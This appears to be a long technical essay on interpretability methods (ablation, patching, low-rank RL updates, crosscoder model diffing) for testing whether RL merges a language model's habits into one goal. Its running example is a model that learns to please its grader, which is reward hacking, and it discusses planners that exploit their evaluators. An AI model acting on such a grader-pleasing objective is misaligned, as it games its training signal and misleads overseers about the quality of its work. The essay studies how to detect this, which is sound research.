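Researchers use "localized" for several easily confused properties. A network's neurons may form clusters, with strong connections within each cluster and weak connections between them. Its behaviour may depend mainly on a few components. RL may have changed only a few of its weights, or changed them in only a few directions. A network can have one of these properties without the others, and only the dependence of behaviour on components is direct evidence about goals.

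### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection between two neurons is a line whose strength is the absolute value of the weight. They divided the neurons into groups *X*₁ to *X*ₖ and scored the division with the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ W(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ).

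Here W(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections leaving a group, and vol(*X*ᵢ) is the sum, over the group's neurons, of the strengths of all connections at each neuron. Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it, so a low total means well-separated groups. Searching every division would take far too long, so they used spectral clustering, an algorithm that finds a good division from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the graph.

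If a network were divided into 12 equal groups and its connections were unrelated to the groups, about 11/12 of each group's connections would lead outside it, and the normalised cut would be about 11. Filan and colleagues' small fully connected image classifiers scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and training usually lowered the score. Because a few unusually large weights can create clusters by accident, the researchers compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were often more clustered than all 50 copies.

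A cluster found in a network's weights may not do a distinct job. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) switched off one cluster at a time and compared the damage with that from switching off 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. An unusually large share of the clusters were important to performance, though the average cluster was not always more important than a random group.

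Clusters are a poor measure of goal unification because separate habits can produce them too. In one of Filan and colleagues' experiments, a network was given two digits side by side. In one version the task was to add them, and in the other the digits were identical and the task was just to name the digit. The adding network was more clustered relative to shuffled networks, probably because it could process the two halves independently. Similarly, a model with separate habits for coding, refunds and research might be more clustered than one with a single objective.

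Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small RL agents to move around grids, and penalised long connections to encourage clusters. Their search for clusters started from another common measure, modularity:

*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*).

The sum covers pairs of neurons in the same group. *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of their connection, *k*ᵢ is the total strength of neuron *i*'s connections, and *m* is the total strength of all connections in the network. *Q* is high when groups have stronger internal connections than chance would produce.

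The agents developed separate modules for movement along each axis. When the task was to reach one of two keys, both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key, however strong the penalty. The modules therefore shared information about the goal, and a search for a separate goal cluster would have missed it. But that information came from the environment, so the result is weak evidence of where a network would store a learned objective.

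Recent work on language models looks at which neurons different tasks share. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tasks which use the same network in the human brain, such as maths and computer code, also share more neurons in large models. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) report that altering the neurons most important for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 per cent on tasks of the same broad kind and by 2.5 per cent on others. The modules in these studies are for abilities, and a model could use all of them to pursue one goal.

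Li and Li trained Pythia-410M from scratch and measured it at every step to see how such sharing forms. For two similar grammar tasks, they compared the 1 per cent of neurons that contributed most to each. Before training, 15 per cent of these neurons were the same, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. The overlap then rose to between 53 and 61 per cent in two jumps, at steps 19 and 80. A second run had jumps at similar points.

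The experiment covered only the very start of pretraining, but it has two lessons for later stages. High overlap means little without a starting value, because similar wording and the network's architecture can produce it before the model learns anything. The shared neurons can also change while overlap stays steady or rises. During the first jump, the shared group grew by 71 per cent but kept only 60 per cent of its earlier members, so tracking a fixed list of neurons would have misjudged the change.

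### Concentration of causal effects

To find out which parts of a model a behaviour depends on, researchers usually ablate components such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. They replace a component's output with zero or its average over many inputs, then measure how much the behaviour changes.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run. For example, researchers could give a model the same refund request twice, saying in the first prompt that the grader rewards politeness and in the second that it rewards correct payments. They would then copy one component's activations from the second run into the first and check whether the model pays the refund instead of apologising. Unlike ablation, which shows only that a component matters, patching can show which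 outcome it promotes.

Patching also works between checkpoints. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, gave a base model and a fine-tuned version the same input, copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and measured how much of the fine-tuned model's improvement this recovered. In Pythia-410M, five components were enough to recover more than 90 per cent of the improvement on biomedical questions and on MMLU. Improvement was measured by the probability the model gave to the right answer, so the result concerns knowledge and skill.

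The participation ratio summarises how many components share an effect. If *e*ᵢ is the size of the effect of altering component *i*, ignoring its sign, then

participation ratio = (Σ *e*ᵢ)² / Σ *e*ᵢ².

Ten equal effects give a ratio of 10. One effect of 0.91 and nine of 0.01 add up to 1, and their squares add up to 0.829, so the ratio is about 1.2. Doubling every effect leaves the ratio unchanged, which is useful when a behaviour becomes stronger during training without becoming more localized.

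The ratio is very sensitive to noise in large networks. Suppose one component has an effect of 0.91, and another 1,000 have no real effect but measure 0.01 each because the model's answers vary between runs. The ratio is then about 128. If later checkpoints answer less randomly, the noise shrinks and the ratio falls, even if the computation has not become more localized. Researchers should estimate the noise from repeated runs of the unaltered model and count only effects that clearly exceed it. They should also use the same kind of component at every checkpoint, since a network has far more neurons than attention heads.

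Adding up the separate effects of components that work in sequence can also count the same effect twice. In Asiaee's example, one component affects the output only through another, so patching either one restores the whole effect, and the participation ratio is 2. Researchers therefore need to patch groups of components together as well. Other parts of the network may compensate for an ablated component, making its measured effect too small.

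Localization varies widely between tasks, even within one study. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares two tasks built on different eight-element mathematical groups, in which a model must track a changing state. In one task, cutting a single attention connection removed 94 per cent of the effect under study. In the other, cutting any single component removed at most 24 per cent, and cutting a route of four connections removed 69 per cent. In both tasks, the model stored the state in only one or two of 3,584 dimensions. An objective could likewise occupy one direction while many components read it and act on it, and the participation ratio over components would then be high.

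It is also uncertain how often a small group of neurons is enough to produce a behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports groups of at most 128 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that passed tests for being both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The groups passed on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and the example behaviours included grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic.

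### Separating the goal from the ability to reach it

Two tests can separate the components that affect which outcome a model pursues from those that affect only how well it performs. In one, the model is free to choose between outcomes, as in the earlier examples of the payment program, the refund and the research summary. In the other, the prompt says exactly which outcome to produce, and the researchers check whether the model can still produce it. Suppose ablating three components one at a time gives these results:

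| Component ablated | Pleases the grader when free to choose | Succeeds when told which outcome to produce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% |
| A | 30% | 89% |
| B | 35% | 40% |
| C | 79% | 88% |

Component A is a good candidate for goal-relevant computation. Ablating B changes the model's choices almost as much as ablating A does, but it also leaves the model unable to do the work, so B probably supports an ability rather than a goal. Ablating C has little effect on the model's choices or its ability to do the work.

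Component A could still encode a belief about what the grader rewards rather than the goal of pleasing it. Researchers can check by asking the ablated model what the grader rewards. If it answers correctly but no longer acts on the answer, the ablation has affected something closer to the goal. However, the ablation might only have made the model's choices erratic, so it would be stronger evidence if the model competently pursued a different goal after researchers patched in activations from a run with that goal.

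Asiaee's method of selecting components is a useful template. It scores a group of components by how well they restore the behaviour of interest, minus a penalty for any change elsewhere, including improvements. In a study of goals, the score could increase with a shift in the outcome pursued and decrease with any change in success on the instructed tasks. The researchers should choose the components on one set of tasks, score them on another, and compare their scores with those of random groups of the same size.

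A very low participation ratio within each task would not establish unification, because each habit in a patchwork could depend on its own single component. Suppose component A controls the model's choices in coding, B in refunds and C in research, each with an effect of 0.9 in its own task and none elsewhere. The ratio is 1 in every task, but it is 3 if researchers first average each component's effects over the three tasks. If A controls the choices in all three, both calculations give 1. If training unifies the model's goals, the ratio for the averaged effects should fall towards the single-task ratios as training proceeds.

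Nobody appears to have published these measurements across a language model's RL checkpoints. Researchers have studied in much more detail where RL changes the weights.

### Where RL changes the weights

Subtracting the weights before RL from those after it gives an update matrix Δ*W* for each weight matrix in the network. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes this as a sum of simple pieces:

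Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in its input (*v*) and writes one direction in its output (*u*), and σ sets its size. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest piece, scaled it to the size of the whole update and added it to the base model. On average, this recovered 99.17 per cent of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. This did not hold for supervised fine-tuning. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that control robots, where the four largest pieces accounted for most of the gain.

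The headline figure overstates how concentrated the update is. Cai and colleagues plot the reduced model's accuracy divided by the full model's, which gives a higher number than the share of the accuracy gain that the reduced model keeps. If RL raised accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, a reduced model that scored 79.2 would have 99 per cent of the accuracy but 96 per cent of the gain. There is also one piece for every weight matrix, so a model with 36 layers and seven matrices in each has 252 pieces spread through the whole network.

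Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, report another one-direction result, this one about change over time. They saved three models at each of 500 RL steps and found that each weight matrix moved along a nearly straight line at a nearly constant rate. Moving the base model along those lines reproduced nearly all the gain in maths. This makes training more predictable, but it doesn't show that the change is simple, because the direction of each line is a whole matrix, which may contain many pieces of the kind that Cai and colleagues separated.

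Another line of work counts how many weights change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL changed only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights across ten models, and that retraining just those weights reproduced almost the same model. But the changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices in similar proportions, and the updates were almost full rank, meaning that they had nearly as many independent directions as possible.

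Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which can't record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical RL step changes the weight by about 0.000003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 per cent of weights received a nonzero training signal at each step, yet about 99 per cent of the stored values stayed the same. Small changes can accumulate in a more precise copy of the weights until they are large enough to alter the stored values.

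Rounding is only part of the explanation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five RL runs in *The Path Not Taken* that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The locations of the visible changes overlapped more than chance would predict, and most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that separate RL runs do not share update directions, so they may change many of the same weights in different ways. If the location of an update depends mainly on the starting model, it is weak evidence about which goal the model has learned.

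A concentrated update can also have effects throughout a network. If a company adds one line to its handbook telling staff to check their work, every department may behave differently, but each still follows its own procedures. RL might similarly make a small change that activates careful reasoning wherever the model can already do it. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest piece of the update as a switch of this kind. Conversely, small changes to thousands of weights could all strengthen the influence of one existing objective.

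The largest piece may also omit some of RL's effect on a model's behaviour. When Ye and colleagues kept only that piece in five trained models, scores on a safety benchmark fell in four. In one 32-billion-parameter model, safety fell from 86.6 to 82.2 and instruction-following from 53.4 to 46.7. The smaller pieces may therefore affect behaviour that matters for goals. But the general knowledge score also fell, from 86.5 to 83.4, so part of the loss could be damage from enlarging one piece to the size of the whole update.

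These studies all judged the reduced models by accuracy and benchmark scores. A study of goals could install the largest piece alone, then the remainder alone, and give each model both the free-choice and instructed tasks. If the largest piece reproduced the accuracy but not the preference for pleasing the grader, RL would have concentrated the ability in that piece but not the goal.

### Localization and editing

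Locating a behaviour does not reliably show researchers where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in GPT-J, an older language model. To locate a fact such as "Paris is in France", they added noise to the model's representation of "Paris", then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. They also edited the weights of single layers to make the model give a false answer.

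The layers that restored a fact were not the best ones to edit. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, editing was slightly less successful for facts with stronger signs of storage there (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the localization results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

Later results depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between localization and editing success in one model and 0.33 in another. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that training only the located layers corrected a Qwen-based agent almost as well as broader fine-tuning did. But two rules written in advance failed to predict the results in other model families.

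These findings are stronger evidence against a goal slot than against unification. To study unification, researchers need to identify which parts carry the objective when the model runs normally. They can do this even if the best place to intervene is elsewhere, since intervening on a part can stop a behavior even when that part doesn't carry the objective.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that carefully optimised edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model. Researchers who search for any edit that changes a model's goal may therefore find one almost anywhere. They should instead rely on ablations and on activations from real runs, and test random locations with the same method.

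The most detailed recent comparison, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026), examined the point at which a model wrote the wrong plus or minus sign in maths. In all five fully tested models, late layers determined most of the signs. Steering against the sign's direction corrected between 4 and 93 per cent of the errors, depending on the model and task. It corrected 13 of 14 errors in one test of Llama 3.3 70B, but almost none in Phi-4.

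Part of the difference may come from how Agarwal and colleagues defined localization. They counted how often the decision peaked in the last quarter of the network, and on determinants this happened in a larger share of errors for Phi-4 than for any other model. But about 15 of Phi-4's layers contributed to the sign, while in the other models a handful of layers accounted for most of it. A participation ratio over layers would probably have classed Phi-4 as less localized. Phi-4's margin in favor of its chosen sign was also much larger, so concentration and resistance to steering still need separate measurements.

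### The medical planner

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that even if researchers found a compact component that scored possible actions and determined the model's choices in every task, it might not describe what the system is trying to do. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate *N* possible operation plans. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the planner selects the plan with the lowest estimated risk.

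This planner has an explicit objective in a known place, but its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model suggests. If *N* is 1, the classifier has no influence. With a very large *N*, Belrose and Pope expect plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect clever schemes to avoid lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The classifier learned from ordinary medical plans, so the plans it scores lowest may not be the ones that would best prevent lawsuits.

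The example is a good reason not to infer a goal from a component's label, but the component still matters. When the planner has many plans to choose from, replacing the classifier with one that estimated cost would change its choices, so the classifier helps cause its behaviour. It is still unclear whether "avoid lawsuits" describes those choices outside familiar cases.

Researchers can test that by giving the planner unfamiliar cases in which words associated with safe plans no longer indicate a low risk of a lawsuit. If it keeps choosing plans that mention cleaning and checking, its objective is closer to "sound like a safe plan". The same test applies to a component that seems to make a language model please its grader. If that is what the component does, it should favour answers the grader rewards, even when they look nothing like good answers from training.

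The hospital planner is an imperfect comparison for a trained agent because its two parts learned separately. RL on a whole model can change both which actions it considers and how it evaluates them, and tends to correct mistakes that lower its reward. An agent trained on many tasks is therefore more likely than the planner to pursue its objective flexibly. But RL corrects only mistakes that arise in training, so unfamiliar cases are still the important ones to test.

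## Comparing features across checkpoints with crosscoders

Ablation can show that a model's choices depend on an attention head or a neuron, but a single head or neuron often takes part in many unrelated computations. Features are a finer unit, and if researchers could follow each one across checkpoints, they could see whether a feature that once affected only coding later affects refunds and research too, or whether a new feature replaces several old ones. Comparing the internals of two or more models in this way is called model diffing.

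Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Training one autoencoder per checkpoint and matching the dictionaries afterwards is error-prone, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Read Out*. Each autoencoder numbers its features in its own order, and autoencoders that start from different random seeds learn partly different features. If feature 812 at step 500 has no close match at step 1,000, the model may have lost that feature, or the second autoencoder may have divided the same information differently.

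### Building a crosscoder

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method for comparing both layers and models. To apply it to checkpoints, researchers run the same text through each checkpoint *c* and record its activations *x*(*c*) at one layer. The crosscoder then calculates how strongly each feature is present:

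*f* = ReLU( Σ *W*(*c*)*x*(*c*) + *b* ).

Each checkpoint has its own encoder weights *W*(*c*), but the crosscoder adds the results together, so all checkpoints share one list of feature strengths *f*. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

*x̂*(*c*) = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ(*c*) + *b*(*c*).

Here *d*ᵢ(*c*) is the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *c*. Training minimises

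Σ ‖*x*(*c*) − *x̂*(*c*)‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ ( Σ ‖*d*ᵢ(*c*)‖ ).

The first part is the reconstruction error, summed over checkpoints. The second is a sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty), which grows as more features are used at once. Without it, the crosscoder could rebuild the activations from dense mixtures that correspond to no recognisable concept.

Under this definition, a feature stays the same feature as long as it is active on the same text, even if its direction changes. This suits a study of training, because the direction a model uses for a concept may change over thousands of steps.

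### Reading a feature's history from its decoders

Because the checkpoints share *f*, the length of *d*ᵢ(*c*) shows how much an active feature contributes at checkpoint *c*. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

*r*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ(late)‖ / ( ‖*d*ᵢ(early)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(late)‖ ).

It is near 0 for a feature that only the early checkpoint uses, near 1 for one that only the late checkpoint uses, and near 0.5 for one that both use equally. The angle between the two directions gives further information, and its cosine is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Five features might have these values:

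| Early norm | Late norm | Relative norm | Cosine | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | Old and unchanged |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | – | Faded |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.95 | – | New |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Strengthened |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Rotated |

Only the ratio of a feature's decoder norms is meaningful, because multiplying the feature's strength by ten and dividing all its decoders by ten gives the same reconstruction. Researchers should also scale each checkpoint's activations to the same average size before fitting. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a chat-tuned model had larger activations than its base model, which pushed even the shared features towards the chat model's end of the scale.

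Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that the features fell into three clear groups. Of one million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of the rest were shared. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious interpretation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several concepts.

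A few thousand of the shared features had unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. But a rotated feature can keep the same function if later layers adjust to its new direction. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) tested for a mismatch between the features' directions and the final step of a small image classifier that had learned five tasks in turn. Rebuilding that step to fit the features' current directions restored accuracy on the first task but hardly helped on the others, so they concluded that the classifier had lost accuracy on those tasks mainly because the features had faded. A change in a feature's decoder direction is therefore a reason to test the feature with an intervention.

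### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues describe two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one checkpoint when both have it.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak feature. Suppose a feature's true contribution on some text has size *a* at one checkpoint, and no other feature overlaps with it. The crosscoder is trained to minimise (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, where *z* is the fitted contribution. The best *z* is *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a late contribution of 5 shrinks to 4, but an early contribution of 0.8 shrinks to 0. The fitted relative norm is therefore 1, while the true one is 5/5.8, or 0.86. A feature that grew gradually during RL would seem to exist only at the late checkpoint.

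Latent decoupling is more dangerous for a study of unification because it can make an unchanged feature look like goal unification. If both checkpoints have one feature meaning "a grader will score this", the crosscoder could represent it as a single shared feature. It could also use a late-only feature for all graded tasks and two early-only features, one for graded code and one for graded refunds. Two narrow features would then seem to have been replaced by a general one. On a coding task, the shared feature incurs a penalty of *f* times the sum of its early and late norms. The late-only feature and the early-only code feature together incur exactly the same penalty, so training does not favor the accurate description over the inaccurate one.

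Minder and colleagues check for both problems with latent scaling. They take a feature *j* that seems new and ask how well its late direction explains the early model's activations *h*, by finding the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼ(late) − *h*(*x*)‖²

over many texts *x*. They do the same for the late model and divide the early β by the late one. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the late model, while a ratio near 1 means that it was present all along. Repeating the calculation on the early model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, because that is where the missing feature ends up. Repeating it on the reconstruction itself detects decoupling.

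In Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the usual penalty found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed these checks. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. For a batch of *n* inputs, it keeps the *nk* largest contributions and sets the rest to zero. Weak features no longer shrink, and in the grader example the inaccurate description takes two of the *nk* places, while the accurate one takes one. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the checks.

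They also tested whether relative decoder norm identified the features that mattered. They added selected chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens tested, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50 per cent of the gap, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. In the crosscoder with the penalty, relative norm did not indicate which features mattered. Similar artefacts appeared in models trained with RL for reasoning and medical knowledge.

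A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK still has an incomplete dictionary. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it captured. The absence of a feature for a shared objective is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no such objective.

The shared list of strengths also limits the standard crosscoder. Suppose a feature is active only on code early in RL and later becomes active on refunds too, which is one way for a habit to grow into a general objective. On any refund request, the crosscoder has to give the feature the same strength at both checkpoints, so it will probably represent the change as an old coding feature and a separate new one. Minder and colleagues accordingly say that they can't distinguish new features from old ones that have become active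 in different places. The gate used by He and colleagues partly avoids this problem by turning a feature on at a checkpoint only if its contribution there is large enough. They adapted the gate from a crosscoder by Ge and colleagues.

### Small changes and different architectures

RL may alter a model's goals through changes that are small compared with everything else in its activations. A crosscoder gains little from representing such changes, since it can reduce its error more by describing what the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations, Δ = *x*(late) − *x*(early):

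‖ Δ − Σ *f*ᵢ [*d*ᵢ(late) − *d*ᵢ(early)] ‖².

They reserve 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that are not shared, and the sum covers only that part. They also train on answers written by both models, so that the training text contains the differences in behaviour.

The Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models it was tested on. Others had fine-tuned each model to have a narrow peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give risky financial advice. A crosscoder with designated shared features, which reserves part of its dictionary for what the models have in common, succeeded on six, and two plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five each. A success meant that steering with the feature and reading the text that most activated it both pointed to the peculiarity. This criterion leaves room for judgement, since one of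 the ten successes was a model trained to like cats, where steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts and made the base model talk about animals in general.

Because this method is so strongly geared toward finding differences, Kassem and colleagues also applied it to two identical copies of a model. Relative norms for the unshared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. It is well suited to finding a weak goal-related feature, but less suited to counting how many features a model uses, since the researchers decide in advance how much of the dictionary goes to differences.

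Their results also show that fine-tuning does not necessarily create the discovered direction. For the models trained on harmful advice, steering the original model along that direction made it misbehave too, although it did not normally do so.

Comparing model families requires another variation of the crosscoder, because the models may have activations of different sizes and split text into different tokens. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) aligned the text and divided the dictionary into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B and shared features. They used this dedicated-feature crosscoder to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and found a Qwen feature that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with each feature had the expected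 effect.

In simulations where the researchers knew the true features, the divided dictionary found more of the exclusive ones than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. That trade-off is reasonable for a safety audit, where a missed feature is worse than a false alarm, but in a study of unification the false positives would distort the count of exclusive features.

Crosscoders can also compare models of different sizes within a family. Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to ten layers of three models of increasing size. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared a group of features largely separate from the smallest model's. They took this as a sign that new kinds of representation appear with scale, but did not investigate what those features represented.

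### From two checkpoints to many

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied crosscoders to pretraining. They used Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each, and chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed sharply. They trained each crosscoder on two or three checkpoints at a time. They tested the models on grammar, for example whether a model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject.

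They also replaced relative decoder norm with a measure of each feature's effect on the model's output. For every feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much removing the feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct word, then divided by the feature's total across checkpoints. In Pythia, a feature for the word-ending "-ans" scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. More generally, features for specific word pieces gave way to features for grammatical categories.

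The BLOOM experiment is the nearest precedent for a study of unification, with languages in place of tasks. For each of six languages, Bayazit and colleagues listed the ten features that mattered most for subject-verb number agreement, then counted how many each pair of languages shared. The overlap was moderate after 6 billion tokens, fell slightly for the four European languages at 55 billion, and was clearly highest at 341 billion. Accuracy was about the same at the last two checkpoints, so features can become more general without a visible gain in performance.

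Some of that overlap was trivial, however, since most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation and brackets. The authors also estimated the effects from gradients and interpreted the features by reading examples.

He and colleagues followed features over many more checkpoints, 32 in each of four models. They fitted their dictionaries to the unembedding matrix, the weights that convert the model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. Fitting them this way requires no text, but it covers only the last step of the computation. In Pythia, the matrix reorganised between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through pretraining. Before that, its scores could fail to reflect information already present in the activations. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint scored "is" above "are". When the researchers applied the final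 checkpoint's matrix to the same activations, "are" scored higher.

A feature can therefore gain influence without changing, if later parts of the network learn to use it. If the feature represents a goal, this would still count as unification. A causal test would detect this change, which relative decoder norm would miss.

An alternative to crosscoders is to let the dictionary change along with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the autoencoder too, so that each feature has a known starting point.

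### Crosscoders and reinforcement learning

Very little work covers RL, and most of it compares two finished models. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) uses crosscoders on a pair of models, one of them a reasoning model, to find features that make the word "wait" more or less likely. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing to track evaluation awareness over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. No published study appears to fit a crosscoder to a series of RL checkpoints and measure goals.

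The closest work is *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* by Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026). They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that RL had trained to call tools, such as a function that splits a list. When they divided the crosscoder's dictionary so that some features were exclusive to the RL model, steering that model along one of those features raised the share of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points. With a plain crosscoder, the largest gain was 70 points and required 33 features.

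The number of features needed depends heavily on the design of the dictionary, which is a serious problem for any study that counts features. Both dictionaries describe the same two models, so the results don't show that RL concentrated tool use in one feature or that it spread tool use over 33. A single feature from the plain crosscoder already gave 47.5 points, and with only 40 prompts per test, the margins of error were about 17 points or more each way.

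The single feature also did not closely resemble a goal. It responded to the markers and layout of a tool call, so steering probably pushed the model into the right format. Oddly, replacing the RL model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised correct calls from 19 to 50 per cent, averaged over 48 crosscoders. Running a model on reconstructed activations can therefore change its behaviour even if no one alters a feature.

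### Counting the contexts that each feature covers

A study of unification could begin with ten kinds of task and about six checkpoints from one RL run, including the last one before RL. Researchers would fit one BatchTopK crosscoder to all six checkpoints, using the same text for each. They would then ablate each feature's direction in each checkpoint's own activations, so the dictionary's reconstruction errors wouldn't matter. This also works on tasks where the crosscoder would wrongly set the feature's strength, which all the checkpoints share, to zero.

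The experiment should record the candidate goal's influence, for example how often the model picks the option its grader would score higher when it is free to choose. A feature counts in a context if removing it changes this rate clearly more than removing random features of similar strength and frequency, without lowering the model's success on instructed tasks by as much. Its effect should also have the same sign in every context. A feature that raises the rate in coding tasks but lowers it in refund tasks is not evidence of a shared objective.

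Testing every feature this way would take far too long, so researchers could draw up a shortlist with gradient estimates, as Bayazit and colleagues did, and carry out real ablations only on that. The results might look like one of these:

| Checkpoint | Features that count | Contexts per feature | Features per context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Late, possibility A | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
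| Late, possibility B | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Late, possibility C | 30 | 6 | 18 |

Unification predicts possibility A, in which each task depends on as many features as before, but the tasks share them, so the total falls. In B the total also falls, but each feature still serves one task, so the habits have only become more compact. In C, features cover more contexts without becoming fewer. That could happen if all the effects grew and more of them passed the threshold. To guard against this, researchers should also express each effect as a share of the total in its context, or use the participation ratio, which has no threshold.

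Researchers should then remove the six features in A together and check that the model stops favouring the grader in all ten tasks. If it stops in only some of them, the count omits features that matter. They should also repeat the test on a few kinds of task that were not used to choose the features.

### How the dictionary could create the trend

A small dictionary has to merge related concepts, while a large one can separate them. For example, "a grader will score this" may be one entry in a small dictionary but split into entries for graded code, graded refunds and graded research in a large one. The same model would then appear to have a shared objective only when analyzed with the small dictionary. The study should therefore use one dictionary for all checkpoints and repeat the analysis with dictionaries of several sizes. The counts will differ, but the trend should go in the same direction.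 Kassem and colleagues got similar results when they made their dictionary about six times larger, although they were looking for particular features rather than counting them.

Splitting can also affect some checkpoints more than others. If early activations differ greatly from the rest, the crosscoder may reconstruct them badly and break them into fragments, which would make the early model look more like a patchwork. Bayazit and colleagues found more features that were never active and somewhat worse reconstructions when the checkpoints were far apart in pretraining. Researchers should report the reconstruction error for each checkpoint. If both the error and the number of features fall over the run, they could add early checkpoints to the dictionary's training until the errors are similar, then count the features again.

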